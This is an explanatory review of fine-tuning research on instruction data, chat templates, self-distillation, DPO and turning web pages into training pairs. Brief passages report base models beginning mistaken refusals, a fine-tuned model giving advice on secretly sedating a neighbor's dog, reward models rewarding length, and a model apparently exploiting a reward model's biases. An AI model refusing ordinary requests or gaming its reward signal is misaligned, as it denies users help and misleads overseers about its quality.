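Compared with the normally tuned Llama model, the untuned model scores about 3.7 lower on the Bradley-Terry scale and the answers-only model about 0.3 lower, so training on answers alone closed most of the gap.

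The rules work by multiplication. At each step the probability of a token w after the text x becomes

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule makes the model increasingly likely to stop as the answer gets longer. Another applies fixed changes to 15 tokens, for instance making "I" and "We" less likely, because base models often used such words to begin a mistaken refusal. The last penalizes tokens that the answer already contains. Without the stopping rule, the win rate fell from 24.4% to 10.4%, the largest drop of the three.

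Hewitt and colleagues attribute these results to what the base model can already do. They took pairs of prompts and checked whether a model, given one prompt, assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to a good answer to the other prompt. The untuned Llama model did so 80.4% of the time and the fine-tuned one 77.4%. An untuned model thus matches requests with suitable answers about as well as a tuned one, but it assigns even higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another question. Any change that makes answers in general more likely can then lead the model to produce the right one.

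It is unclear where the base models learned this connection. An and colleagues suggest it came from question-and-answer threads in the web text. Llama 2's developers may also have included instruction data in its pretraining, but OLMo's developers did not intentionally do so, and its results are similar. Training on chess games did not produce general answers, and Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is because nearly all the games open with one of a few moves. The model they compared against in their tests was weak by current standards, and they concede that the rule-based model's sample answers were coherent but mostly not good.

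Prompts can also be useful training material. Developers usually mask the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to produce only the answer, but in the doctoral thesis *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025), models learned to produce both. This helped most when the dataset was small or paired long prompts with short answers. These models fitted the training answers less closely but predicted unseen answers better, so training on the prompt seems to reduce overfitting.

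### What the chat template has to match

The names of a template's markers seem to matter little before fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the labels "user" and "assistant" with "A" and "B" and reached the same conclusions. After fine-tuning, the model's behavior depends on the markers it was trained with, which is why Hugging Face warns against using another model's template.

Some inconsistencies are harmless. An and colleagues trained models on answers alone, without any user turns, yet the models handled user turns in use. Errors at the end of an answer are more dangerous. If a faulty script omits the closing marker from 20% of the training answers, a model that fits these data well will give the marker a probability of about 0.8 where an answer should end. If the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, roughly one answer in five will run on, and the model may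 invent a message from the user.

Zhou and colleagues added a new token to close each turn, in case the base model had already learned a different use for the existing end-of-text token. Developers can avoid a mismatch without additional examples by using software that applies the same template to the training data and to live conversations.

### Style without accuracy

A model can match an assistant's style closely and still get the facts wrong. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, collected from public websites and chat servers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

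On tests with answer keys, though, the imitation models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse, however much imitation data the team added. These tests covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming. In one of the team's examples, ChatGPT and an imitation model answered a question about two reinforcement learning algorithms. Both answers had an introduction, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss the errors.

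These findings partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, since fine-tuning on broad data transferred style but left the model's knowledge unchanged. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. But the findings also undermine the evidence for LIMA, because that evidence came from crowd workers and model judges too.

Narrow imitation worked better than broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, and a model trained on them approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Some of this gain may come from format. The test counts only exact matches as correct, so a model that learns to answer with just a name will score higher without knowing more. The team also suspects that a conversational style caused some of the losses after broad imitation.

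### Reasoning and new facts

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) compared the two kinds of data directly by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K (the grade-school math test called GSM above). The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging instructions from the LIMA experiments, preferred the LIMA model's answers in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K model's in 0.24%. On questions that require combining two facts, however, GPT-4o favored the more accurate model.

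With up to 10,000 task examples, accuracy in mathematics, coding and multi-step questions rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curve has to flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Better formatting accounts for only part of the rise. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in each model's wrong answers. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 problems.

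Their evidence that fine-tuning helps models learn new facts is weaker. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's training, including some that required a further step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed artist. They then fine-tuned two models on the events: the base model and a version that had already practiced multi-step questions. The practiced model scored 55% on the harder questions and the base model 37%, but they had started at 27% and 12%, so both gained about as much. When they put the relevant event in the prompt instead, the practiced model gained 44 points and the base model 22. Practice clearly improved the model's use of facts in the prompt, but did much less to help it learn facts from fine-tuning.

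### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

These results leave a dispute about what "superficial" means. If 7,500 worked problems raise a model's score, they may have taught it to reason, or they may have made an ability it already had more reliable. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, sidestep this question by counting information. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, they define

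C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

The program has to contain, in compressed form, whatever adapts the model: a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Standard software libraries don't count toward its length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one without it.

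For some tasks the programs are tiny. The untuned models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems, but a program of about 545 bytes raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones added little. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best score. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the models' developers, programs longer than about a kilobyte made hardly any difference, but the developers had included training data for GSM8K.

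Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore argue that the hypothesis can hold even if scores keep rising with more data, since a high enough target may always require more information. This is a fair reply, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because they set no limit on how long a program can be or how low a score can fall before adaptation stops being superficial. Their figures also don't measure how much data a developer has to collect, because they count only the finished program, and finding a good one can take a full training set.

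### What a small dataset can supply

A few added examples can fix specific gaps in format. LIMA's original training examples were all single exchanges, and in six of ten test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained the model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46. Six examples with demanding layouts, such as a product page with set headings, were enough to improve the model's other structured texts, including a marketing plan, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

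A few hundred examples can also teach a model to refuse. An and colleagues mixed 100 to 500 refusals into sets of 1,000 answers, again without the requests that had prompted them. Because each refusal explained its reason, the models could recognize similar requests, and their refusal rates approached those of models trained on complete pairs. Training on very few refusals is less reliable. LIMA, which had 13, responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. One unsafe response gave drug advice to a user who wanted to secretly sedate a neighbor's dog.

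Small general datasets do not improve accuracy. An and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B solved 55.7% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, 51.0% after training on 52,000 Alpaca examples and 43.6% after training on the answers alone. A developer who wants to improve on the base model's accuracy needs many examples of the task itself or a further stage of training. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), for example, a minimal SFT stage taught a one-billion-parameter model only the form of a solution, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

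Developers who test a small dataset should measure the form of the answers separately from their correctness. A model judge or crowd worker can check form, but reliably checking correctness requires an answer key, a program or an expert.

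## Should the answers come from the model being trained?

For instruction data, answers from people or other models usually work well, and they work better if the model being trained already assigns them fairly high probability. For preference data, a model's own answers often help, but a model that still writes poor answers can learn more from better ones from another source.

### Choosing the answers a base model finds probable

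The same prompt often appears in several public datasets with a different answer in each. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) select among these answers with a method called GRAPE. It collects the available answers to each prompt, calculates each one's probability under the base model, and keeps the most probable. SFT then proceeds as usual. The selection requires one pass of the base model over each answer and no extra training.

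Suppose a developer has three answers to "Why is the sky blue?" An answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and a total closer to zero means the answer is more probable.

| Answer | Tokens | Average log probability per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −0.5 | −20 |
| B | 30 | −0.9 | −27 |
| C | 60 | −0.4 | −24 |

GRAPE keeps A, to which the model assigns e⁴ (about 55) times the probability of C and e⁷ (about 1,100) times that of B. C has the highest average log-probability per token, so it would start with the lowest SFT loss and would be chosen if responses were ranked by that average. Its total log-probability is lower than A's only because C is longer, and every extra token lowers the total.

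In the main test, Zhang, Dai and Peng took 350,400 prompts from the training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, each with at least two answers. They compared training on the answers GRAPE chose with training on a random answer to each of the same prompts, and with training on all 1.58 million available examples, 4.5 times as many. The scores are averages over tests of chat, reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming.

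| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE's choice | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Random answer, same prompts | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| All available examples | 33.2 | 26.9 | 42.4 |

GRAPE beat the larger dataset by an average of 6.1 points for Qwen, 5.0 for Mistral and 2.7 for Llama. Its advantage over random answers was 2.4 to 3.9 points, and this comparison is a fairer test of the selection rule because the prompts and the number of examples are the same. The average counts AlpacaEval 2 twice, with and without a correction for length. Those two scores account for over two-thirds of Llama's gain over the larger dataset. Llama's mathematics score hardly changed, while Qwen's rose from 44.0 to 60.0.

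A second experiment controlled better for the quality of the answers. Six outside models answered about 80,800 reasoning and programming prompts, and the team filtered the solutions by their final answers. Training on the solutions selected with GRAPE gave scores 2.7 to 13.8 points higher than training only on solutions from the strongest of the six, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The most capable model therefore isn't always the best source of answers for a much smaller one.

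### A model's own answers as instruction data

These results seem to conflict with Lambert's view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the on-policy requirement "doesn't really apply" to instruction data. One reason Lambert gives is that the SFT loss needs no contrast between a better and a worse answer. But GRAPE doesn't require on-policy answers either. Every answer it selects comes from outside the base model, which could hardly write good answers itself and only ranks the candidates.

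Zhang, Dai and Peng also tested a much closer match. They fine-tuned a base model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4 when trained this way, compared with 36.8 when trained on the dataset's original solutions. For two other models, the drop was 4 to 5 points. The team blames a loss of variety in the solutions, though mistakes in them may also have contributed.

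*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) notes that a training answer may have a low probability either because it is unreliable or because it contains knowledge the model lacks. If a company launched a product after the base model's training, a correct answer that names the product may be less probable than a fluent wrong one. GRAPE would then keep the wrong one. GRAPE is safest when the developer has already checked that all the candidates are correct.

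### Rewriting answers in the model's own words

Self-distillation keeps the content of an outside answer but changes the wording. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024), an already fine-tuned model receives a prompt with its reference answer and writes its own response, using the reference as a guide. After simple quality checks, the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. The method aims to teach a new task without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities such as following general instructions and declining harmful requests. *RAFT* (2026) also filters out rewrites that change the reference's meaning.

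*MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that this might work because training on tokens the model already assigns high probability changes its weights little, whereas training on improbable tokens disrupts its earlier behavior. The SFT loss makes this plausible. At each position, it pushes up the target token's raw score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The push is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. An answer in an unfamiliar style therefore causes strong pushes on many tokens that carry no new information.

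Training on familiar answers may change the weights about as much as training on unfamiliar ones. Zhang, Dai and Peng found that training models on the most probable answers, rather than the least probable, reduced the distance the weights moved by less than 0.5%. If familiar answers do protect earlier abilities, the direction of the change probably matters more than its size.

A 2026 method by Shenfeld and colleagues, also called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), has the model learn from answers it writes during training. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the reference answer in its prompt. Another, the student, gets only the question and writes an answer. At each point in that answer, training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

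Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared SDFT with SFT on four models, using one tool-use task and three sets of science questions. SDFT's average on the new tasks was lower than SFT's for every model, by 2 to 29 points. After training on the tool-use task, three of the four models kept more of their general ability with SDFT than with SFT, by 2.0 to 3.4 points. However, one of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, did not learn the task, and its tool-use score fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a student's early answers are often wrong and give a noisy training signal, so the method suits tasks the model can already partly do.

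They compared SDFT with their own method, which keeps the teacher but uses the reference answer instead of the student's. Their method scored 0.6 to 1.8 points higher than SFT on the new tasks and forgot slightly less. The answers were off-policy, but the training allowed other wordings that were likely under the teacher, whereas SFT treats every token except the reference token as wrong. A softer target may therefore provide some of the benefit of on-policy answers without the need to generate them.

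### Why reward models need recent answers

A reward model has to extrapolate when it scores answers unlike those that judges compared. Suppose the judges compared answers of 100 to 300 words and tended to prefer longer ones, so the reward model learned to add 0.5 for every 100 words. This rule may predict their choices well within that range. But the model would also score a 1,000-word answer 3.5 higher than an otherwise similar 300-word one, and so predict that judges would prefer the longer one 97% of the time, although they never compared answers that long.

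RLHF makes such errors more serious because it trains the model toward whatever answers score high. If longer answers score higher, the model writes longer answers, and they become less like the ones the judges saw.

Meta's developers addressed this problem for Llama 2 (2023) by collecting comparisons in successive batches, with answers from the newest version of the model. Each batch let them update the reward model on the chat model's latest answers before the next round of RLHF changed those answers again. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection. A team whose training falls behind its vendor's delivery schedule may pay for comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts.

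In the main test in *RewardBench 2*, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, all written by a mix of 20 models and some people. Accuracy on the test was a good guide to how well a reward model could pick the best of several finished answers. But the most accurate reward model wasn't necessarily the best for RLHF, because the base model it was built from also mattered. Lambert cites this research in support of on-policy preference data, but a reward model's base model need not be the model that wrote the compared answers.

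### What DPO does with an improbable answer

DPO has no reward model to mislead, but it can struggle with answers the model would almost never write. For a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B, the gradient of its loss is

For a prompt x with preferred answer A and rejected answer B, the gradient of the DPO loss is −β × w × [∇log p(A | x) − ∇log p(B | x)], where w = sigmoid(s(B) − s(A)), s(y) = β × log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)], p is the model being trained, and p₀ is the reference model.

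The symbol ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. A training step therefore makes A more likely and B less likely, and w determines how strongly.

In *P2-DPO*, a paper on models that interpret images, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that w vanishes if A is extremely improbable under the starting model, because dividing by a tiny p₀ makes s(A) enormous. This isn't true at the start of training, though a problem does arise later. At the start, the current and starting models are identical, so both scores are 0 and w is 0.5, however improbable A is.

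Suppose β is 0.1 and A starts with a log probability of −200. If training raises this to −170 and leaves B unchanged, s(A) becomes 3 and w falls to 0.05. DPO then treats the pair as nearly learned, although the probability of A is still about 10⁻⁷⁴. An answer that started at −40 would reach −10 after the same rise, and the model would write it word for word about once in 22,000 attempts.

DPO can also reduce its loss just by lowering the probability of the rejected answer, B, and the probability B loses has to go to other answers. Suppose the model writes B 50% of the time, the preferred answer, A, 1% of the time, and a third answer, C, 49% of the time. If training cuts B to 10% and the others grow in proportion, C rises to 88% and A only to 2%, though no judge has evaluated C. If the answers had been sampled from the model itself, C would probably have been in the comparisons.

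### Evidence for on-policy pairs

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared supervised, reinforcement learning and contrastive methods, first on small artificial problems and then on full-scale language models. They favor methods that sample from the current model or actively lower the probability of bad answers. They call both kinds mode-seeking, meaning that the methods quickly move probability onto some of the good answers without trying to cover every answer in the data. The on-policy answers need not be excellent, as "suboptimal" in the title suggests.

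More recently, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested both sources of answers directly in *CROCO*. They translated 20,000 prompts from Olmo 3's instruction data into six European languages. EuroLLM-9B, the model they were training, wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language. A reward model scored the answers, and each pair consisted of the best answer and one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. For each of seven languages, they tested the model after DPO training on that language alone and after DPO training on all seven together.

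When trained on its own answers, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of the 14 settings, with changes ranging from −1.3 to +3.6 points. With answers from aya-3B, a smaller model, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that where the answers come from matters more than their quality.

The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. When training covered all seven languages, the average gain was about 0.4 points with the model's own answers and 0.2 with aya-3B's. Aya-3B is also a weaker model, so the quality of its answers could explain the difference as well as their origin. A better test would add answers from an outside model at least as good as EuroLLM-9B.

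Generating new answers throughout training didn't help either in a smaller trial on Danish. DPO with answers collected beforehand gained about 0.6 points, while DPO with answers sampled from the model as it changed stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The team suspects the model learned to exploit the reward model's biases, but this second version also used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

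On-policy answers did not prevent forgetting in SFT either. When the team fine-tuned aya-3B on the best of 64 answers it had generated, its scores fell by 3 to 11 points in every language. DPO on pairs of its own answers left its scores almost unchanged. The contrast between the paired answers may have protected the model, as the team argues, but the SFT runs also used a learning rate 40 times as high as the DPO runs.

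### When a model learns more from others' answers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether a model's own answers or other models' answers make better training data depends on the model. They trained three models with DPO, either on UltraFeedback's answers, which came from other models, or on answers the model had just written to the same prompts. The same automatic judge labeled all the preference pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

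| Model | Before DPO | After outside pairs | After its own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr's result reversed in a second round. After training on outside pairs, it reached 33.3% with its own pairs but only 23.8% with more outside pairs. Sun and colleagues explain the reversal by two stages of training. A weak model rarely writes a good answer, so it learns little about what judges want from comparisons among its own answers, and it first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it has learned the broad preferences, it benefits more from high-quality answers, including its own best ones.

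To separate the effects of quality and origin, they also trained Zephyr on pairs from Llama 3, which were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs did no better than Zephyr's own. In the second, the Llama 3 pairs raised Zephyr to 29.3%, so an outside source could supply most of the benefit. Without the length correction, both sets of pairs gave almost the same result, about 37%.

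Sun and colleagues propose a test to choose between the sources. For each prompt, a judge compares two answers from the current model with two from the outside dataset. If the model's answers win more than half of these comparisons, the developer should use on-policy pairs. Before DPO training, Llama 3, Zephyr and Phi-2 won 62%, 40% and 23% of their comparisons, and the test correctly predicted the better source for each.

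The test was sometimes wrong. After a round of training on its own pairs, Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons but still gained more from outside pairs. With another preference-training method in place of DPO, Llama 3 won 66% after a round on outside pairs, but training it on its own pairs then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. A developer would still need to check the trained model before relying on the test.

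### The quality of the chosen answer

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of the chosen and rejected answers separately. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model and used a reward model to rank five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. When they always rejected the worst answer, improving the chosen answer from low-ranked to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they always chose the best answer, the score varied only from 33.6 to 36.5, depending on which answer they rejected.

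They then mixed in pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% didn't raise the score further in either case. These results concern on-policy rejected answers and small shares of the data, so they don't settle whether the chosen answers should also come from the model.

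There is a mathematical reason why rejected answers from the current model may add little. Averaged over a model's own answers, the gradient of the log probability is zero:

Σ p(y) × ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because ∇log p(y) equals ∇p(y)/p(y), and the last because the probabilities add up to 1. If the weight w is nearly the same for every pair, which is roughly true for a small β, the pushes against the rejected answers cancel on average. This leaves only the push towards the chosen answers and a mild penalty for drifting from the starting model. Pan and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment where DPO on fixed chosen answers and newly sampled rejected ones scored 37.6, and SFT on the chosen answers alone scored 35.8.

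### Pairs from two weaker models

A model can learn from preference pairs written by models weaker than itself, so the quality of the chosen answers doesn't seem to set the limit on what it learns. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) improved 8-billion-parameter models with pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Across 11 tests, the result matched Tülu 3, which started from the same base model but used preference data that relied on much stronger models such as GPT-4o. SFT on the weak answers, by contrast, made the models worse.

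A formula from Pan and colleagues helps to explain this. If DPO reached the lowest possible loss, the final probability of an answer would be proportional to

p₀(y) × [share of y among chosen answers / share of y among rejected answers]^(1/β).

Suppose β is 1 and the model being trained answers a question correctly 70% of the time. The stronger outside model is correct 60% of the time and the weaker one 40%. The formula multiplies the probability of a correct answer by 0.6/0.4 and the probability of a wrong answer by 0.4/0.6, which gives 1.05 and 0.20. After these are rescaled to add up to 1, the model is correct 84% of the time, more often than either outside model.

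If the rejected answers came from the model itself, the same formula would multiply the correct answer's probability by 0.6/0.7 and bring the model down to 60%. SFT on the stronger model's answers would also pull it towards 60%. Rejected answers from the model itself are therefore useful only if the chosen answers are better than the model's own. If the chosen and rejected answers both come from other models, they can be useful even when both are worse than the model's own, as long as the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones.

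Ettinger and colleagues applied this idea to Olmo 3's reasoning model, with the much larger size gap described earlier. This shows that a leading open recipe can use off-policy pairs, but it doesn't show that they are better than on-policy pairs, which would require comparing the two on the same prompts.

The approach also depends on the larger model being better at the task. In the example above, if the two outside models' mistakes are independent, 36% of the pairs have a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected one, and 16% have the reverse. On a task where the smaller model is better, such as one it was specially trained for, most pairs with exactly one correct answer would have that answer as the rejected one.

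## Can web pages be turned into instruction data?

Developers can turn web pages into instruction data, and models trained on that data usually answer questions better than models trained on the same pages as plain text. But the pages aren't enough on their own. The requests come from people's own queries or from models trained on existing instruction data, and a model that already follows instructions does much of the selecting and rewriting.

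### What raw web text lacks

A typical web page explains something without responding to a particular request, so it is unclear whether the reader wanted a summary, a list or a single date. The page is written for any visitor, and it often includes menus, advertisements and a long introduction that don't belong in a reply. The web also has the wrong mix of material, because what people publish differs from what they ask an assistant to do. For example, hardly anybody publishes a request to shorten an email to a landlord together with the shortened email.

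Some kinds of text are common in private life but appear on the web only in poor versions. In *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) describe this problem with Polish emails. Their pretraining text included emails and good style guides, but the emails often broke the guides' rules on capital letters and commas. Early versions of their fine-tuned models switched between conventions, and fewer than 100 well-written examples were enough to make the models follow the rules.

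### Inferring the request from the answer

Instruction backtranslation generates a request that an existing passage would answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used it in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* to build a model called Humpback. They started with a LLaMA base model, 3,200 human-written prompts with answers (the seed data), and 502,000 web passages, each taken from under a single heading.

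1. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the seed data in reverse, so that it produced a prompt when given an answer.
2. This copy wrote a prompt for every web passage.
3. A second copy, fine-tuned on the seed data in the normal direction, rated each pair out of 5. The team trained a new model on the best pairs and the seed data.
4. The new model rated all the pairs again, and the team trained the final model on its selection of 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total.

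One passage describes three ways of cutting diamonds, and the model wrote a prompt that fits it well, "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." Another passage advertises a company that coaches disabled people in sports. For that one, the model wrote a prompt in which the company's owner asks what to put in materials for parents, so the answer is the advertisement itself, in the company's voice.

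Selection matters because of pairs like this. Without selection, adding more web pairs brought no improvement. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), which builds on the method, notes that the filter becomes especially important as the dataset grows. With selection, GPT-4 preferred the 65-billion-parameter Humpback to DaVinci003 in 83.7% of comparisons. Against the same opponent, it preferred a model trained on 9,000 human-written examples from the same source as the seed data in 71.8%, and LIMA in 62.7%.

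The second-round model still made many selection errors. On 250 expert-labeled pairs, only 52% of those it chose were good, and it missed more than half of the good ones. Training on the selected web pairs alone also did no better than training on the seed data. The large gains came from combining the two. Li and colleagues suggest that the seed data match the way an assistant answers, while the web pairs add variety.

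Later methods use the passage as source material for the answer instead of as the answer itself. *REInstruct* (2024) uses simple rules to discard unsuitable text, such as passages with punctuation typical of advertising, then generates a prompt and rewrites the passage as a response. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), a model infers the request, drafts its own answer, and then revises the draft using the page. The revised answer keeps the draft's assistant tone and takes its facts from the page. This second method resembles self-distillation, with the web page as the reference answer.

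### Finding questions that already have answers

Some web pages already contain a question and its answer. LIMA took a few hundred from forums, but quiz and homework sites have millions. To collect them, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MAmmoTH2*, trained a simple classifier to tell exam problems from random web pages, used it to search a web crawl, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pick out promising websites. This left 18 million pages.

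Qwen-72B, an open model, then extracted any question-answer pairs from the pages. Only 30% of the pages had one, which gave about 5 million pairs. Qwen-72B and a Mixtral model then tidied the pairs and added the reasoning where a page gave only a result. The finished dataset, WebInstruct, has 10 million pairs, probably because it includes both models' versions.

Training on WebInstruct raised Mistral-7B's score from 36.2% to 68.4% on GSM8K and from 11.2% to 36.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The team had removed pages that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions or answers. In a smaller comparison, pairs from education sites gave better results than pairs from forums on four of five tests.

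Yue and colleagues present these as gains from data that already existed on the web, but some of the improvement probably came from the models that rewrote it. Many of the extracted answers had no explanation, so the models had to write one. In the team's results, a Qwen model of the same size solved about half of the MATH problems, far more than Mistral-7B. In a sample of 50 pairs, rewriting improved 78% but added false content to 10%. Because the sample was so small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

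WebInstruct is also narrow, because its sources contain mainly mathematics and science questions. The team reported its chat results for models it had trained further on public chat, code and mathematics datasets.

### Questions with checkable answers

A bare result makes a poor example to imitate, but it can be enough for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) sets out what the standard method requires: a question q, a reference answer a, and a program V that checks answers. The model writes an output o and receives the reward

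r = V(o, a).

If a physics page has a problem with the answer 12 meters per second, a program can check a model's answer against it without a worked solution. Two newer collections, NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct-verified, contain reasoning questions drawn from the web.

Most web pages have no answer to check. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) explains that methods for applying reinforcement learning to raw text therefore usually reward the model for predicting the next token. This makes any page usable, but the signal is weaker than a checkable answer, because a page shows only one of many reasonable continuations and the model can lose reward for a different one. The paper's own method uses reasoning tasks with checkable answers instead.

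### Adding questions to pretraining text

The methods so far produce data for fine-tuning. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) instead added questions and answers to pretraining data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on datasets that pair texts with tasks about them, then used it to write roughly five short question-answer pairs per web page. They did this for a fifth of a 100-billion-token collection and placed the resulting 200 million pairs after their source pages.

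A 500-million-parameter model trained on web pages with the new questions added averaged 46.6 on nine tests, compared with 45.1 for one trained on the same number of tokens from the pages alone. A 1.3-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 points. Adding only the training data of the model that wrote the questions lowered the smaller model's average to 44.4, so the gain came from the new questions.

The team then gave both of the smaller models the same instruction tuning. The one whose pretraining data included questions quickly moved ahead on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Its advantage therefore went beyond early practice with a format that the other model could soon learn.

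### FineInstructions, step by step

Many of these questions, such as "What club does Helen like?", make sense only next to the page. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) wanted questions that stand alone and resemble what people ask. They also replaced the pages entirely, training a model from scratch on only requests and answers.

1. **Collecting queries.** The team gathered about 21.5 million queries from forums, search engines, chatbot logs and existing instruction datasets. They removed harmful queries and those that overlapped with common tests.
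2. **Making templates.** A small model replaced the specific details in each query with labeled blanks. This gave about 18 million templates, each with a description of the kind of document that could answer it.
3. **Matching.** Another model converted descriptions and documents into vectors, and the software looked for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.865. Each document had six vectors, one for the whole text and five for different regions, so that requests could draw on any part of a long page. When several templates matched, the software sampled them so that the mix of simple and complex requests resembled that in real chatbot logs.
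4. **Writing the pair.** A 3-billion-parameter model filled in the blanks and composed an answer, at least 80% of it copied from the document. To save computation, it wrote only the beginning and end of each excerpt, and a program filled in the rest.
5. **Filtering.** A model judge scored each pair from 1 to 5, and the team kept those with at least a 4.

One of the documents is an article from a journal for family doctors about writing clearer medical notes. It begins with malpractice suits and the poor training of medical students, and only later explains what a note should contain. The software matched the article with a template for requesting guidelines on writing some type of document for some type of reader. The completed request is for guidelines on writing a medical note, awkwardly described as "healthcare-related".

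The answer opens with a new sentence, "To write a medical note, consider the following guidelines." It then copies the article, starting where the article introduces six elements for documenting a confirmed diagnosis. This rightly skips the introduction, but the request was about medical notes in general, not only those with a confirmed diagnosis. Copying limits how many facts the model can invent, but it also keeps the source's mistakes. For example, an answer about diabetes, taken from a mailing list, repeats the misspelling "xerosomia" (for xerostomia, or dry mouth).

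### Results for 1.8-billion-parameter models

Patel and colleagues trained models on two collections of web pages and on FineInstructions data made from the same pages, keeping the number of tokens equal. They also tested other ways of converting the pages. MixEval combines questions from existing academic tests, and a model judge compares each response with a reference answer. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the FineInstructions model's answers on AlpacaEval.

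| Training data | MixEval | FineInstructions win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller collection, 23 billion tokens** | | |
| Original pages | 17.8 | 73.6% |
| Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8 | 68.2% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7 | – |
| **Larger collection, 300 billion tokens** | | |
| Original pages | 24.0 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased pages | 22.8 | 65.1% |
| Pages with added questions and answers | 27.1 | 76.1% |
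| Nemotron-CC, a mixture of conversions | 24.5 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | – |

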